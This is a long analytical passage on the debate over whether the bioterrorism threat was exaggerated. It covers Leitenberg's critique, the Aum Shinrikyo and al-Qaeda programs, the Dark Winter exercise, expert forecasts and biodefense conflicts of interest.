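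Leitenberg found little sign that terrorists had hired experts from state programs, which Graham and Talent had argued would let them avoid the technical difficulties. Only about ten scientists were known to have left the former Soviet Union for countries that worried weapons analysts, and most had not come from the institutes that mainly served the weapons program. When Iran offered generous pay to staff at one of the main Soviet weapons institutes in the mid-1990s, nobody accepted. No state was known to have helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon. These findings make Henderson's story of the half-empty laboratory less frightening, but a list of known cases could miss a secret recruit, and the Soviet program itself had stayed hidden for years.

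### How the response could add to the danger

Leitenberg also argued that the response was making an attack more likely. His best evidence was a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to a deputy in April 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Leitenberg concluded that American officials had helped to provoke al-Qaeda's biological weapons program.

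The message is good evidence that the warnings caught al-Qaeda's attention, but weaker evidence that terrorists would have stayed away from biological weapons without them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began its attempts in 1990, several years before the public campaign that Leitenberg described. And al-Qaeda's effort had achieved very little when American forces interrupted it in 2001.

Leitenberg also worried about biodefense research. To defend against a weapon, scientists may want to learn how an attacker would make it, and that work can look the same as a weapons program. In the late 1990s American agencies secretly ran several projects to study how an enemy might make or use biological weapons, and the government left four of them out of its annual declarations under the 1972 treaty. One was a CIA project to build and test a model of a Soviet biological bomb. Joshua Lederberg, a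 biologist who had advised the government on such weapons for decades, heard about it and warned that it raised questions about compliance with the treaty and would look like work on offensive weapons if it became public. Leitenberg thought that American intelligence agencies would treat the same work in another country as proof of a weapons program.

Homeland Security officials replied that they could not plan a defense without knowing how a weapon might work. That is a reasonable answer for some of the research, but it doesn't explain why the government failed to declare the work or why no outside body was checking it. Leitenberg's prediction of an arms race was less well supported than his other arguments. He wrote that "one can assume" Russia was running a smaller copy of the American program, the kind of unsupported inference he criticized in others.

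The biodefense program also trained more people to work with dangerous organisms. In 2005 Leitenberg said that nobody could tell what the anthrax letters revealed about terrorists until investigators identified the sender. After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, Leitenberg argued that the main risk came from trained insiders. The letters may therefore be the best support for his view that biodefense could create danger. But they also show that a skilled person could carry out an attack, and Danzig wanted the country to prepare for that possibility.

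### The public-health critique

Victor Sidel, Robert Gould and Hillel Cohen, two physicians and an epidemiologist, accused the government in *Bioterrorism Preparedness* (2002) of exaggerating the threat to support military and police agendas. They complained of money diverted from more urgent health needs and of useless or dangerous preventive measures. They also thought health agencies were losing their independence.

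One group of critics gave as their main example of exaggeration Secretary of Defense William Cohen, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. They cited a count of 285 incidents worldwide since 1976 in which someone had used a chemical or biological weapon, most of which did little harm. By comparison, contaminated food was making 76 million Americans ill and killing 5,000 every year.

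The authors also worried that public health was losing its independence. A health secretary had announced, with apparent pride, that the public health system was now "integrated directly into the national security system." The authors thought this would drive away the patients whom health workers most needed to reach. Poor people and immigrants who distrust the police may avoid a clinic that shares information with them, and African Americans had reason to remember the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left men with syphilis untreated for decades. The authors also cited a newspaper report that, early in the anthrax outbreak, senior Bush administration officials told the surgeon general and the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention not to speak publicly, just when people needed medical advice.

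After the government began vaccinating health workers against smallpox, Cohen, Gould and Sidel returned to the subject in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* (2004). They wrote that several people had died and many had fallen seriously ill because of the program, although there was no clear evidence that a threat of exposure had ever existed. They added that the anthrax deaths might never have happened if secret military laboratories had not been operating. In the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, an expert committee agreed that this was not a typical public health program, because it rested on national security considerations. But the committee saw both opportunities and difficulties in health agencies working with security agencies.

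Defenders replied that the two aims supported each other. A health department that can spot an anthrax outbreak can also spot a natural one, and *Preparing for and Preventing Bioterrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, described a stronger public health system as the key to protecting the country. Sidel and his colleagues also wanted a stronger system, but they doubted that health agencies could build it on a fear of terrorism without adopting their funders' priorities. Markowitz and Rosner gave this doubt some support in a report for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. They found that state budget crises and Washington's shift of attention to smallpox and the war in Iraq had reduced the early promise of better health services.

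Leitenberg made a similar objection to spin-offs, saying that the government could always buy them directly for a fraction of the price. His critique depends on what terrorists can do, so he would have to revise it if a capable group appeared. The doctors' concern about trust, however, would apply even if the warnings were accurate, since a patient who fears the police will still stay away from the clinic. As a remedy, Leitenberg wanted proper threat assessments and National Security Council oversight of biodefense research. Sidel and his colleagues wanted to keep medicine apart from the security agencies in the long run, and they thought that reducing poverty, violence and stocks of weapons would do more to prevent bioterrorism.

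### Wrong, unsupported or insincere

Critics often failed to separate the charges that the estimates were wrong, that nobody had evidence for them, and that the people making them did not believe them. Each charge needs its own proof, because an estimate can lack evidence and still turn out to be right, and people can be wrong in good faith.

Leitenberg could check the claims that were about the past. Frist said, for example, that the Soviet Union had stockpiled 5,000 tons of anthrax a year, but Alibek, the only source for the size of the stockpile, had never put it above 200 tons in total. Forecasts are much harder to refute, because decades can pass without an attack even if there is a small chance of one each year. Leitenberg's own estimate has the same problem, since he called a terrorist attack an event of "extremely low probability" without being able to measure that probability. Pearson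 agreed that the chance was probably low but thought it might be higher than Leitenberg believed. He also criticized Leitenberg for saying little about future technology or about how bad an attack could be.

Leonard Cole (2005) went further in the defenders' favor in *The problem of biological weapons*, his review of the 2004 book for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. He wrote that whether anyone had exaggerated the threat was "largely a matter of perception." He pointed to the Oregon sect, which made more than 750 people ill in 1984 with a nurse's help but without great sophistication, and thought a more dangerous organism might have been devastating. He also defended the press coverage of late 2001, arguing that when a New York woman with no known exposure died of anthrax that October, reporters could not have known the outbreak was nearly over.

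Cole was right about the press. The Oregon case also counts against some of Leitenberg's broader claims, such as that no terrorist group had mastered even the basics of microbiology. But nobody died in Oregon, and contaminating salad bars is very different from the mass attacks in the scenarios. How much people should worry about a rare disaster is partly a matter of perception, but the size of the Soviet stockpile and the number of trained people on the Pentagon's team are matters of fact.

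The charge that the estimates lacked support is easier to prove, because a critic need only check what evidence the estimators had at the time. The Government Accountability Office made this charge, and a federal commission on terrorism complained in 1999 that analysts concentrated on worst cases and neglected less damaging but more likely attacks. Danzig himself conceded that the numbers were missing, and he argued for preparing anyway without supplying them.

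Estimates from mathematical models can be far less certain than they look. In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a Stanford professor, estimated that a terrorist who poisoned part of the milk supply might affect more than half a million people. He acknowledged that three of the quantities in his model were each uncertain by several powers of ten. Leitenberg took this to mean a factor of at least a thousand for each, and multiplied the three to conclude that the estimate could be off by a factor of a billion. That would require all three errors to be as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a factor of about 100,000 is more realistic, which could still reduce the estimate from half a million people to five.

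The charge of insincerity needs evidence of what people believed, such as an email expressing private doubts or proof that a speaker knew a claim was false. Leitenberg made the charge outright, writing that the danger had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" and that an "edifice of institutes, programs, conferences, and publicists" kept the alarm going. In *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Bain and Cirincione (2006) welcomed his monograph as an antidote to exaggeration. Leitenberg also made his case in a February 2006 newspaper article headed "Bioterrorism, Hyped."

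By 2009 he was arguing openly that the officials, research institutes, journals and contractors that had grown up around biodefense funding had an interest in promoting alarm. The warnings had by then helped to produce $57 billion in federal budget authority, and these groups were calling for more. He quoted the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman as saying that bioterrorism "was becoming a cash cow."

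An interest of this kind is a good reason to check someone's claims, but it is poor evidence that they are lying. People who fear an attack are more likely to choose a career in preventing one, so their income may follow from their beliefs. Much of what Leitenberg reported is also evidence against deceit. He asked whether the people who wrote one series of government exercises had known about earlier research that made their plots implausible, and called them ignorant if they had not and incompetent if they had. He wrote that Vice President Dick Cheney, whose office pushed hard for biodefense, reportedly believed that he might soon be a victim himself. O'Toole's center cut the rate at which smallpox spread in its exercises from ten new cases per patient to three, the historical average, although one of its staff had still been defending the higher figure the year before.

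Leitenberg's best evidence of bad faith, though not proof, concerned the organizers of the Atlantic Storm exercise. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons program, had said that only state-backed terrorists could obtain smallpox and use it as a weapon. The organizers had elsewhere cited the sentence next to this one, so they must have seen it. They may have thought Patrick was out of date, but they did not tell the players that he disagreed with the premise. Leitenberg also wrote that some people acknowledged the exaggeration and defended it as the only way to get public money for preparation. He did not name them, so this is weaker evidence than a signed admission would be.

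Henderson's warnings are the hardest of the advocates' to explain by financial motives. In 1998, when the biodefense budget was still small, he was already complaining that the country had long ignored and denied the threat. He was asking for substantial new funds, and his center stood to gain if the government agreed. But he had spent his career eradicating smallpox and had reason to fear its return regardless of funding.

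## How hard a mass attack is, and how the forecasts turned out

By the end of 2001, two terrorist groups had seriously tried to develop biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo worked on them for about four years in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda ran a smaller program in Afghanistan before American forces arrived. Neither group is known to have harmed anyone with a germ or a toxin. Both sides of the argument over what terrorists could do have cited the two programs as evidence.

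### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara, who came to preach that the world was about to end. After the group spent millions of dollars on a run for parliament in 1990 and won almost no votes, Asahara decided to bring about the apocalypse himself. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in three other countries.

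Japanese investigators concentrated on the cult's chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently never questioned its leaders in detail about the biological ones. Danzig's team did so through interviews and letters with former leaders over several years, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2011), whose board he chaired. Philipp Bleek, who had worked on the early stages of the project, discussed in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* what the findings meant for the wider threat.

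Few terrorist groups could match Aum's resources. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and it built its own facilities for the work. The head of its biological program had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult tried a bacterial toxin first and anthrax later, and several times released large amounts of what it had made in and around Tokyo. No person appears to have fallen ill, and cult members who accidentally exposed themselves also stayed well. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a harmful organism. The cult turned to chemical weapons, and in 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

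Bleek thought that if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, it would have failed at later ones, and he concluded that bioterrorism is harder than people often make it sound. Asahara decided that American talk of the bioterrorist threat was a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Al-Zawahiri later took similar talk as a hint that biological weapons were worth pursuing.

Danzig's team drew a more worrying lesson and compared the situation to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded. Aum was careless as well as unlucky. It began large-scale production without evidence that its product was dangerous, a mistake that a more methodical group might not make. The authorities did not stop the cult. Police took samples in 1993 after neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.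 The cult kept trying despite repeated failures, and it moved from murdering individuals to attacking crowds with little sign of hesitation.

Aum had more money and patience than almost any other terrorist organization but could not make a biological weapon that worked. Its failure is strong evidence against O'Toole's claim that such a weapon is easier to put together than an engine. It is much weaker evidence about what a small team of the right specialists could do, because Aum never had such a team. The anthrax letters are the closest case of that kind, if Ivins sent them.

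### Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan

Al-Qaeda started later and with far less money. According to Leitenberg, its first investment in unconventional weapons, around 1998, was $2,000 to $4,000 for a chemical project. Al-Zawahiri soon dismissed the project as "wasted effort and money" and concluded that the group needed a specialist.

Al-Qaeda found a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate, who went to scientific conferences in Europe, collected papers and tried to buy cultures, but he was not willing to do laboratory work. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biology from a California university, did that work instead, spending several months of 2001 at a site near Kandahar airport. His associates said he never obtained a harmful strain of anthrax. In December 2001 American forces took the site and Malaysia arrested Sufaat.

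American officials gave very different accounts of how far al-Qaeda had got. In February 2002 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, said that searches of more than 110 sites had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon. The same month the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told the Senate that Osama bin Laden had been "pursuing" a sophisticated research program. A year later he said that bin Laden had "a sophisticated biological weapons capability." The declassified papers that Leitenberg obtained described plans, purchases and reading lists, but gave no sign that laboratory work had begun.

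In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence gave a more alarming assessment of al-Qaeda's program. It called the program "extensive, well-organized" and more advanced than analysts had assumed before the war, with work at several sites. According to some reports, al-Qaeda had a culture of an agent that the commission did not name. The commission said it was unclear whether those reports were reliable, and its sources remain classified. Leitenberg asked one of its members whether this intelligence deserved any less skepticism than the earlier claims about Iraq, and the member said it did not.

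Nobody disputes that al-Qaeda wanted a biological weapon. Advocates can fairly say that the invasion of Afghanistan interrupted the program while it was still growing, so its failure is not evidence of what it would have produced with another five years. But by 2009 Leitenberg knew of no sign that al-Qaeda had resumed the work, or that any other international terrorist group had started a program.

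The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) wrote, in a follow-up to *World at Risk*, that biological weapons were "well within" the present capabilities of al-Qaeda's network. In the next sentence, the commission wrote that al-Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists, which implies that it did not yet have it.

False alarms made the record look worse than it was. After a raid on a London apartment in 2003, a first test seemed to show ricin, a plant poison. The government's laboratory found none, but a member of its staff mistakenly told the police it had found traces. Two years later, a United Nations group still reported that al-Qaeda's associates in Britain had come close to an attack. Researchers who re-examined 28 supposed cases of chemical and biological terrorism for two books found that several of the most cited had never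 happened.

### Skill that instructions do not carry

Both groups could read the scientific literature, but it did not help them much. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons programs, attribute failures like these to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues rather than from written instructions. Instructions describe what happens when the work goes well, but it usually takes years of working beside someone experienced to be able to tell when it is going badly and have some idea what to try next.

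Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that organizations matter as much as individuals. A weapon requires several kinds of expertise, so somebody has to bring the experts together, keep them together and let them talk freely. States have found this difficult even with large budgets. It is harder still for terrorists, who have to hide, move and keep secrets from one another. In 1990, for example, three of Aum's leaders were arrested over a land purchase, and the cult took apart its own weapons facilities because it feared a police raid.

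Danzig accepted much of this. At the launch of his study, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel," while a trained chemist can follow a recipe, so he thought chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, a policy brief from the journal *International Security*, applied the point to government analysts, arguing that they paid too much attention to narrow technical details and too little to the social conditions that determine whether a particular group could use a technique. It added that the analysts had only occasional contact with scientific advisers.

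Advocates usually reply that spreading technology lowers the barrier, because work that once took an expert can increasingly be done with a kit, a machine or a service that anyone can order. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who sat on Graham and Talent's commission, told Congress in January 2009 that the same biotechnology that produces new medicines was giving more and more people "the capacity to kill massively" (Belfer Center, *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*). After the Covid pandemic, CTC Sentinel (2022), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, devoted two special issues to whether terrorists might exploit such advances. The argument has since been extended to artificial intelligence.

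How much a new tool matters depends on how many of the difficulties it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes five steps and a group has an even chance of managing each. It will succeed about 3 percent of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A tool that makes one step certain raises the group's chance of success only from 3 to 6 percent. If technology raises the chance at every step from 50 to 80 percent, the group succeeds 33 percent of the time, about ten times the original rate. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a more detailed model of the same kind, which starts with the number of people who have the intent and resources and estimates the likely number of deaths.

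Multiplying the probabilities of each step assumes that the steps are independent, so it may understate the chance of success. A group with one very good specialist will do better at several steps, and a patient group can try again after a failure. But using a convenient new machine often requires additional skills.

If the barriers to a mass attack had been falling quickly, later groups should have got further than Aum did, and there is little public sign of that. But hardly anyone is known to have tried, so this is weak evidence. The tacit-knowledge argument explains the past failures well, but we can't use it to predict how long the skills involved will stay scarce.

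### Dark Winter

Officials drew their picture of a mass attack less from these cases than from exercises. The most famous, Dark Winter, took place in June 2001, three months before the anthrax letters. O'Toole's center at Johns Hopkins ran it with the Center for Strategic and International Studies and two other institutes over two days at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. In the script, terrorists released smallpox in the United States, and within 51 days, according to ProPublica, 3 million people had caught it and a third of them had died.

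That toll depended heavily on the organizers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, each original case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of spread, compared with 27 if each patient infects three others and 8 if each infects two. If the 3 million cases came from three rounds, the same outbreak would have reached about 81,000 cases at three infections per patient and 24,000 at two, even with no effort to stop it.

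J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication program at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought ten infections per patient was far too high. In *America's bioterror bugaboo*, a 2009 Los Angeles Times opinion article, he explained that smallpox patients are "knocked off their feet" by fever and pain before they become contagious. They are in bed by then and meet few people, so each generally infects one or two others.

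Published estimates mostly fell between the two. Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, writing in *Nature* at the end of 2001, estimated 3.5 to 6 from historical epidemics in populations with almost no immunity.

The organizers replied that Americans had little immunity left, because routine vaccination had ended in 1972, and that doctors who had never seen smallpox would be slow to recognize it. They thought a transmission rate below ten would have been unreasonably optimistic, and that ten might be too low.

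Some of this disagreement arises because Lane was describing how smallpox usually behaved, while the organizers were describing its early spread among unprotected people before any response. But Gani and Leach's range also applies to people without immunity, and its upper end is little more than half the organizers' figure of ten. A rate of ten might be defensible as a severe test of the first few weeks. It is much harder to defend over several rounds of infection, because by then doctors would recognize the disease and frightened people would be staying at home.

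Stephen Morse, a Columbia University specialist in emerging diseases, defended O'Toole's exercises as "teaching tools" that had alerted a complacent country. O'Toole said that most of the players had not known such an attack was possible. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, objected to the effect on the players. He said that Dark Winter had produced "shock and awe" among the officials who took part and had driven disastrous policies afterward. Leitenberg was still critical in *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), where he judged that the exercises of the period had ranged from "very highly exaggerated to hysterical."

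Morse's defense holds if the lesson was that hospitals and governors were unprepared for almost any rate of spread, but it does not justify the projection of a million deaths.

### Asking the experts

With so few cases to count, people who wanted a probability had to ask for opinions. Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in late 2004 and early 2005, and 85 replied. One question was how likely terrorists were to carry out a major biological attack with numerous fatalities. Lugar published the answers in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005).

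The experts' median estimate of the chance of such an attack was 10 percent over the next five years and 20 percent over ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7 and 32.6 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. The ten-year estimates ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

Lugar wrote that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll." He had chosen people from the left and the right whose opinions he valued, including William Cohen, who had held up the bag of sugar on television, and Joseph Cirincione, who soon afterward praised Leitenberg's monograph. Almost four-fifths thought their country spent too little on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and none thought it spent too much. Lugar suggested that the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack might be as high as 70 percent over ten years, although he acknowledged that nobody could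 properly calculate it from the separate answers.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey and almost two decades of writing that cited it in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. They found that most of those documents repeated the numbers without Lugar's warning. They also noticed that nearly all respondents had answered nearly every question on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which raises doubts about how much expertise was behind each answer.

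None of the attacks that Lugar asked about had happened by 2009, when Arms Control Wonk, a specialist blog, remarked that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the five-year estimates to be valid. Its author admitted to being bad at statistics. The estimates could be valid without any attack, because a person who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen. The decade passed quietly, as the median expert thought most likely. That refutes anyone who answered 100 percent and counts somewhat against the high answers.

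Experts in a later survey again disagreed widely about the chance of a large biological attack within ten years. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) published the survey in *Science* as *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* to inform a government review of risky research on viruses. They reasoned that nobody could weigh the security risk of such research without first judging how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country. They described this kind of assessment as "fraught with uncertainty."

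In a more recent forecasting tournament, participants compared dangers, which may be an easier task. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, both the experts and forecasters with good track records thought biological risks were less likely than nuclear war or artificial intelligence to cause a global catastrophe.

The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 risk assessment still based its likelihoods largely on the expert judgments that Leitenberg had objected to. It looked more rigorous than a survey because its computer model worked through over a million combinations of variables, many of them hundreds of times, but repeating the calculations did not make the underlying estimates more reliable.

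The National Academies committee that reviewed the model in 2008 wanted it to assume an attacker who adapts, because an attacker may well know which vaccine the government has just bought and can choose another weapon. A model with fixed probabilities will therefore overstate how much buying the vaccine reduces the danger. The committee advised the department not to base decisions on the model until the department had corrected its faults.

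The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, like Leitenberg, complained that the assessment took little account of real adversaries. It added that the results could not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease, a comparison that was needed to set a budget. Leitenberg later criticized the separate assessments behind BioShield's material threat determinations on the same grounds.

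### The forecast for 2013

Most warnings were too vague to check. The commission led by Graham and Talent was an exception because its forecast gave a probability and a date.

The commission judged that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency," it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It added that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The director of national intelligence endorsed the judgment within a month. Public statements of the forecast tended to omit the opening condition. Graham left it out of the version broadcast on National Public Radio in Michele Kelemen's *WMD Attack Likely By 2013* (2008).

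The commission later gave four grounds for its view: terrorists were trying to get such weapons, the weapons suited their tactics, terrorists had the reach and organization to use them, and the materials and technology were spreading. These are reasons to think an attack was possible and perhaps becoming more likely, but none yields a probability above 50 percent. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objected that the commission made no attempt in more than 100 pages to show how it arrived at the odds. It also noted that Allison had made similar forecasts before. In 1995 he expected nuclear terrorism against American targets by the end of the decade unless the government acted, and in 2004 he called a nuclear attack on America within ten years more likely than not.

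Henry Sokolski, a commissioner who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, questioned what the forecast covered. In the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, he said it depended on a government estimate in which an attack could mean a single letter that killed one or several people. Graham replied that the anthrax letters had killed only five people but had cost billions of dollars. His point about the damage is fair, but few people who heard the forecast on the news are likely to have realized that it could mean a single letter.

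No attack by the end of 2013 met the forecast in its ordinary sense. The sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed at least hundreds of people, but it was a chemical attack in a civil war, and Western governments and human rights investigators blamed the Syrian army. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator, apparently to frame a rival, but they injured nobody. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, which American law defines very broadly. The forecast came true only under a definition that broad, which covers attacks much less alarming than the "successful" nuclear or biological attack that Allison had told Congress it meant.

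The forecast made an exception for decisive action, but that does not explain why it failed either. In January 2010 the commission gave the government an F for its ability to respond to a biological attack and wrote that the risk had continued to grow, so by its own account decisive action had not been taken.

Even so, one missed forecast is modest evidence. If the commission's forecast is taken as a 50 percent chance of an attack, it gave the actual outcome, no attack, a 50 percent chance, while a rival forecast of 5 percent would have given that outcome a 95 percent chance.

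0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

The outcome favors the rival forecast by 1.9 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible in 2008 should have been about 66 percent confident in the rival by 2014, which is a real shift but not enough to settle the argument. If "more likely than not" meant 70 percent, the ratio rises to about 3 to 1.

The years since then provide more evidence. A 50 percent chance over five years is about 13 percent a year. If the risk had stayed at that level from December 2008 to October 2026, the chance of no attack in that time would be about 8 percent. At the rival estimate's rate, it would be 83 percent, so the absence of an attack favors the rival estimate by roughly 10 to 1.

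| Forecast or rate | Chance of an attack | Chance of no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, biological attack within ten years, median | 20% | 80% |
| Lugar survey, same question, average | 33% | 67% |
| 2008 commission, by the end of 2013 | 50% | 50% |
| Rival, by the end of 2013 | 5% | 95% |
| Commission's rate continued to October 2026 | 92% | 8% |
| Rival's rate continued to October 2026 | 17% | 83% |

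The 8 percent is evidence against the view that the yearly danger has been that high all along. It can't be used to judge the commission's forecast, because the commission claimed nothing about the years after 2013 and conditions changed. The count is limited to nuclear and biological attacks, the kinds the commission had in mind, because the Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria after 2013.

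Frist's ten-year forecast of 2005 fared worse, because he had called an attack inevitable. The only events that could count in his favor are the ricin letters, which were hardly the existential threat he had described. Danzig and Henderson were more careful. Danzig declined to give a probability and Henderson asked for preparations, so the years without a mass attack neither refute them nor show they were right.

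### Why no mass attack came

If a predicted disaster does not happen, the forecaster can always say that the precautions worked. The commission had already offered support for this claim by arguing that the country's ability to limit the effects of an attack deters bioterrorism. Someone who expects a vaccine to reduce the harm from an attack may decide not to attempt one.

The commission had just graded those defenses F, which weakens this explanation. The forecast also covered the whole world, and most countries had nothing like the American stockpile, so an attacker deterred by American vaccines could have struck elsewhere. And medicines do little to prevent the building closures and general fear that made the anthrax letters so expensive.

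Military and police action better explains why the predicted mass attack did not happen. The invasion of Afghanistan ended the only biological program that al-Qaeda is known to have had, and arrests removed several of the people in it. The biodefense budget did not fund the invasion or the arrests.

Many groups may never have wanted such a weapon. Yoram Schweitzer, an Israeli terrorism specialist whom Leitenberg cites, said groups are held back by dependence on a state sponsor, the opinion of their supporters at home and abroad, and fear for their own survival. Aum had no state sponsor to lose and did not care about outside opinion, which may be why it went ahead. This restraint would explain why so few groups tried, and those that did would have failed because the work is difficult. A new group may feel no such restraint, and the work may get easier.

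The absence of attacks is poor evidence that biodefense spending prevented them, because there would also have been no attacks if hardly anyone had been able or willing to carry one out. The defenses may still be worth buying as insurance, even if they never deter anyone.

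## Advisers and companies that gained from the warnings

Leitenberg accused officials, research institutes and contractors across the biodefense field of having a stake in alarm about bioterrorism. Reporters and congressional investigators examined financial interests in particular cases. The best documented cases involve Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector; Richard Danzig, the former Navy Secretary who made the "reload" argument; and Emergent BioSolutions, which supplies anthrax vaccine to the national stockpile.

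People have a conflict of interest when their advice could bring them money, funding or standing, whether or not that prospect changes the advice. By that definition all three had one, although Danzig says he did not.

### Ken Alibek

Alibek defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992 from Biopreparat, the civilian agency that ran the Soviet weapons program. He told American intelligence that the program had employed at least 30,000 scientists at dozens of sites. In the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, Thomas Monath, a former Army biodefense specialist who later led a group advising the CIA, credited him with the first information about the program's scale. Monath thought Alibek had influenced many of the people who decided how the country should respond, and said concern about smallpox in particular "was driven by Alibek."

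Those early accounts described a program that Alibek had helped to run, but many of his later claims were about other countries. He said that Soviet specialists had gone to Iraq and North Korea and that both countries might have anthrax and smallpox. In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, he said there was "no doubt in my mind" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Searchers found no biological weapons there. Four years later Alibek still maintained that people who had visited Iraqi sites had told him of an offensive program, and he said, "We need to look for the traces."

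Philip Russell, a retired Army general and physician who worked on smallpox defenses for the Bush administration, was convinced that Alibek had firsthand knowledge of Soviet anthrax production. But Russell came to think him "more fanciful than precise" on other subjects, such as genetically altered smallpox, because when pressed, Alibek turned out to have heard the story from somebody else. Alibek told the newspaper that he had taken those claims from articles in Russian scientific journals.

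Charles Bailey's doubts carry more weight because he was Alibek's friend. Bailey had directed the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, worked with Alibek at several companies and helped build his reputation with the military. In 1999 Alibek had written that he was convinced a large part of the Soviet program survived, but in 2005, on a visit to his home city in Kazakhstan, he said that the Russians had stopped all such work by the early 1990s. When the newspaper asked Bailey whether the inconsistency made him reassess Alibek's earlier statements about biological threats around the world, he said, "Definitely, it does."

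None of this makes the early testimony false. Alibek knew the Soviet program as it stood in 1992, but his claims about later years or Iraq rested on reading and hearsay. Officials who had found him reliable about Soviet anthrax seem to have trusted him similarly on subjects where he had no special access.

By his own count, Alibek won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organizations that hired him. Some of this money paid for laboratory research, and the newspaper did not report how much he kept. One company where he was an executive won a $3.59 million Pentagon contract in July 2001, before the anthrax letters.

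Some of the money came through earmarks, in which members of Congress direct an agency to fund a particular project, often without the usual competition on merit. Alibek's chief supporter was James Saxton, a New Jersey congressman who chaired a subcommittee on terrorism. At a hearing in March 2004, Saxton told Anthony Tether, the head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, "You need to be more on his side." Tether had resisted spending more because Alibek was testing several drugs mixed together, making it hard to tell which ones worked. He continued the funding after Alibek agreed to run experiments that Tether's staff had outlined, and said some of the later work in mice showed promise. Alibek's lobbyist was Saxton's former chief of staff. Saxton said national security was his only reason for helping Alibek.

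Alibek also promoted remedies for the dangers he described. He warned Congress about germs altered to defeat vaccines and antibiotics. In 2004 he joined the advisory board of a San Diego company and co-wrote a report on its blood filter. In it he claimed that the filter would work against such germs and pointed out that Project BioShield had money available. The company said he served without pay but that it might pay him for consulting later. By 2007 he was planning a factory in Ukraine to make cheap antibiotics and antiviral drugs for the Strategic National Stockpile.

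Some of Alibek's scientific claims also drew criticism. In 2003 his university announced research by him and a colleague suggesting that smallpox vaccination might increase immunity to HIV. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had already declined to publish the research, and *The Lancet* also rejected a paper on it. D. A. Henderson, who feared smallpox as much as Alibek did, said the idea was "straight off the wall." Alibek attributed such criticism to professional jealousy.

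He said his purpose was scientific and that he wanted to raise awareness of biological weapons. He did little to hide his businesses, and advertisements for an immune-system pill sold under his name mentioned his testimony to Congress.

### Richard Danzig

Danzig warned about biological weapons well before he had a financial interest in the subject. As Under Secretary of the Navy, he called them "inexpensive and accessible" in *Biological Warfare* (Danzig, 1996) and complained that the country was neglecting its defenses. He asked for masks, detectors, better intelligence and more work on antibiotics, and thought fairly small sums would bring substantial improvements.

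Human Genome Sciences, a biotechnology company in Maryland, appointed Danzig to its board in May 2001. It started looking for an anthrax drug only after the letters that autumn, so he is very unlikely to have joined to promote one. The company chose an antitoxin, later called raxibacumab, or raxi, which neutralizes the poison that anthrax bacteria release in the body, whereas antibiotics kill the bacteria. Danzig encouraged the work. He told the company that the drug would benefit both the public and the company's finances, according to *Anthrax drug brings $334 million to Pentagon advisor's biotech firm* (Willman, 2013), a Los Angeles Times investigation.

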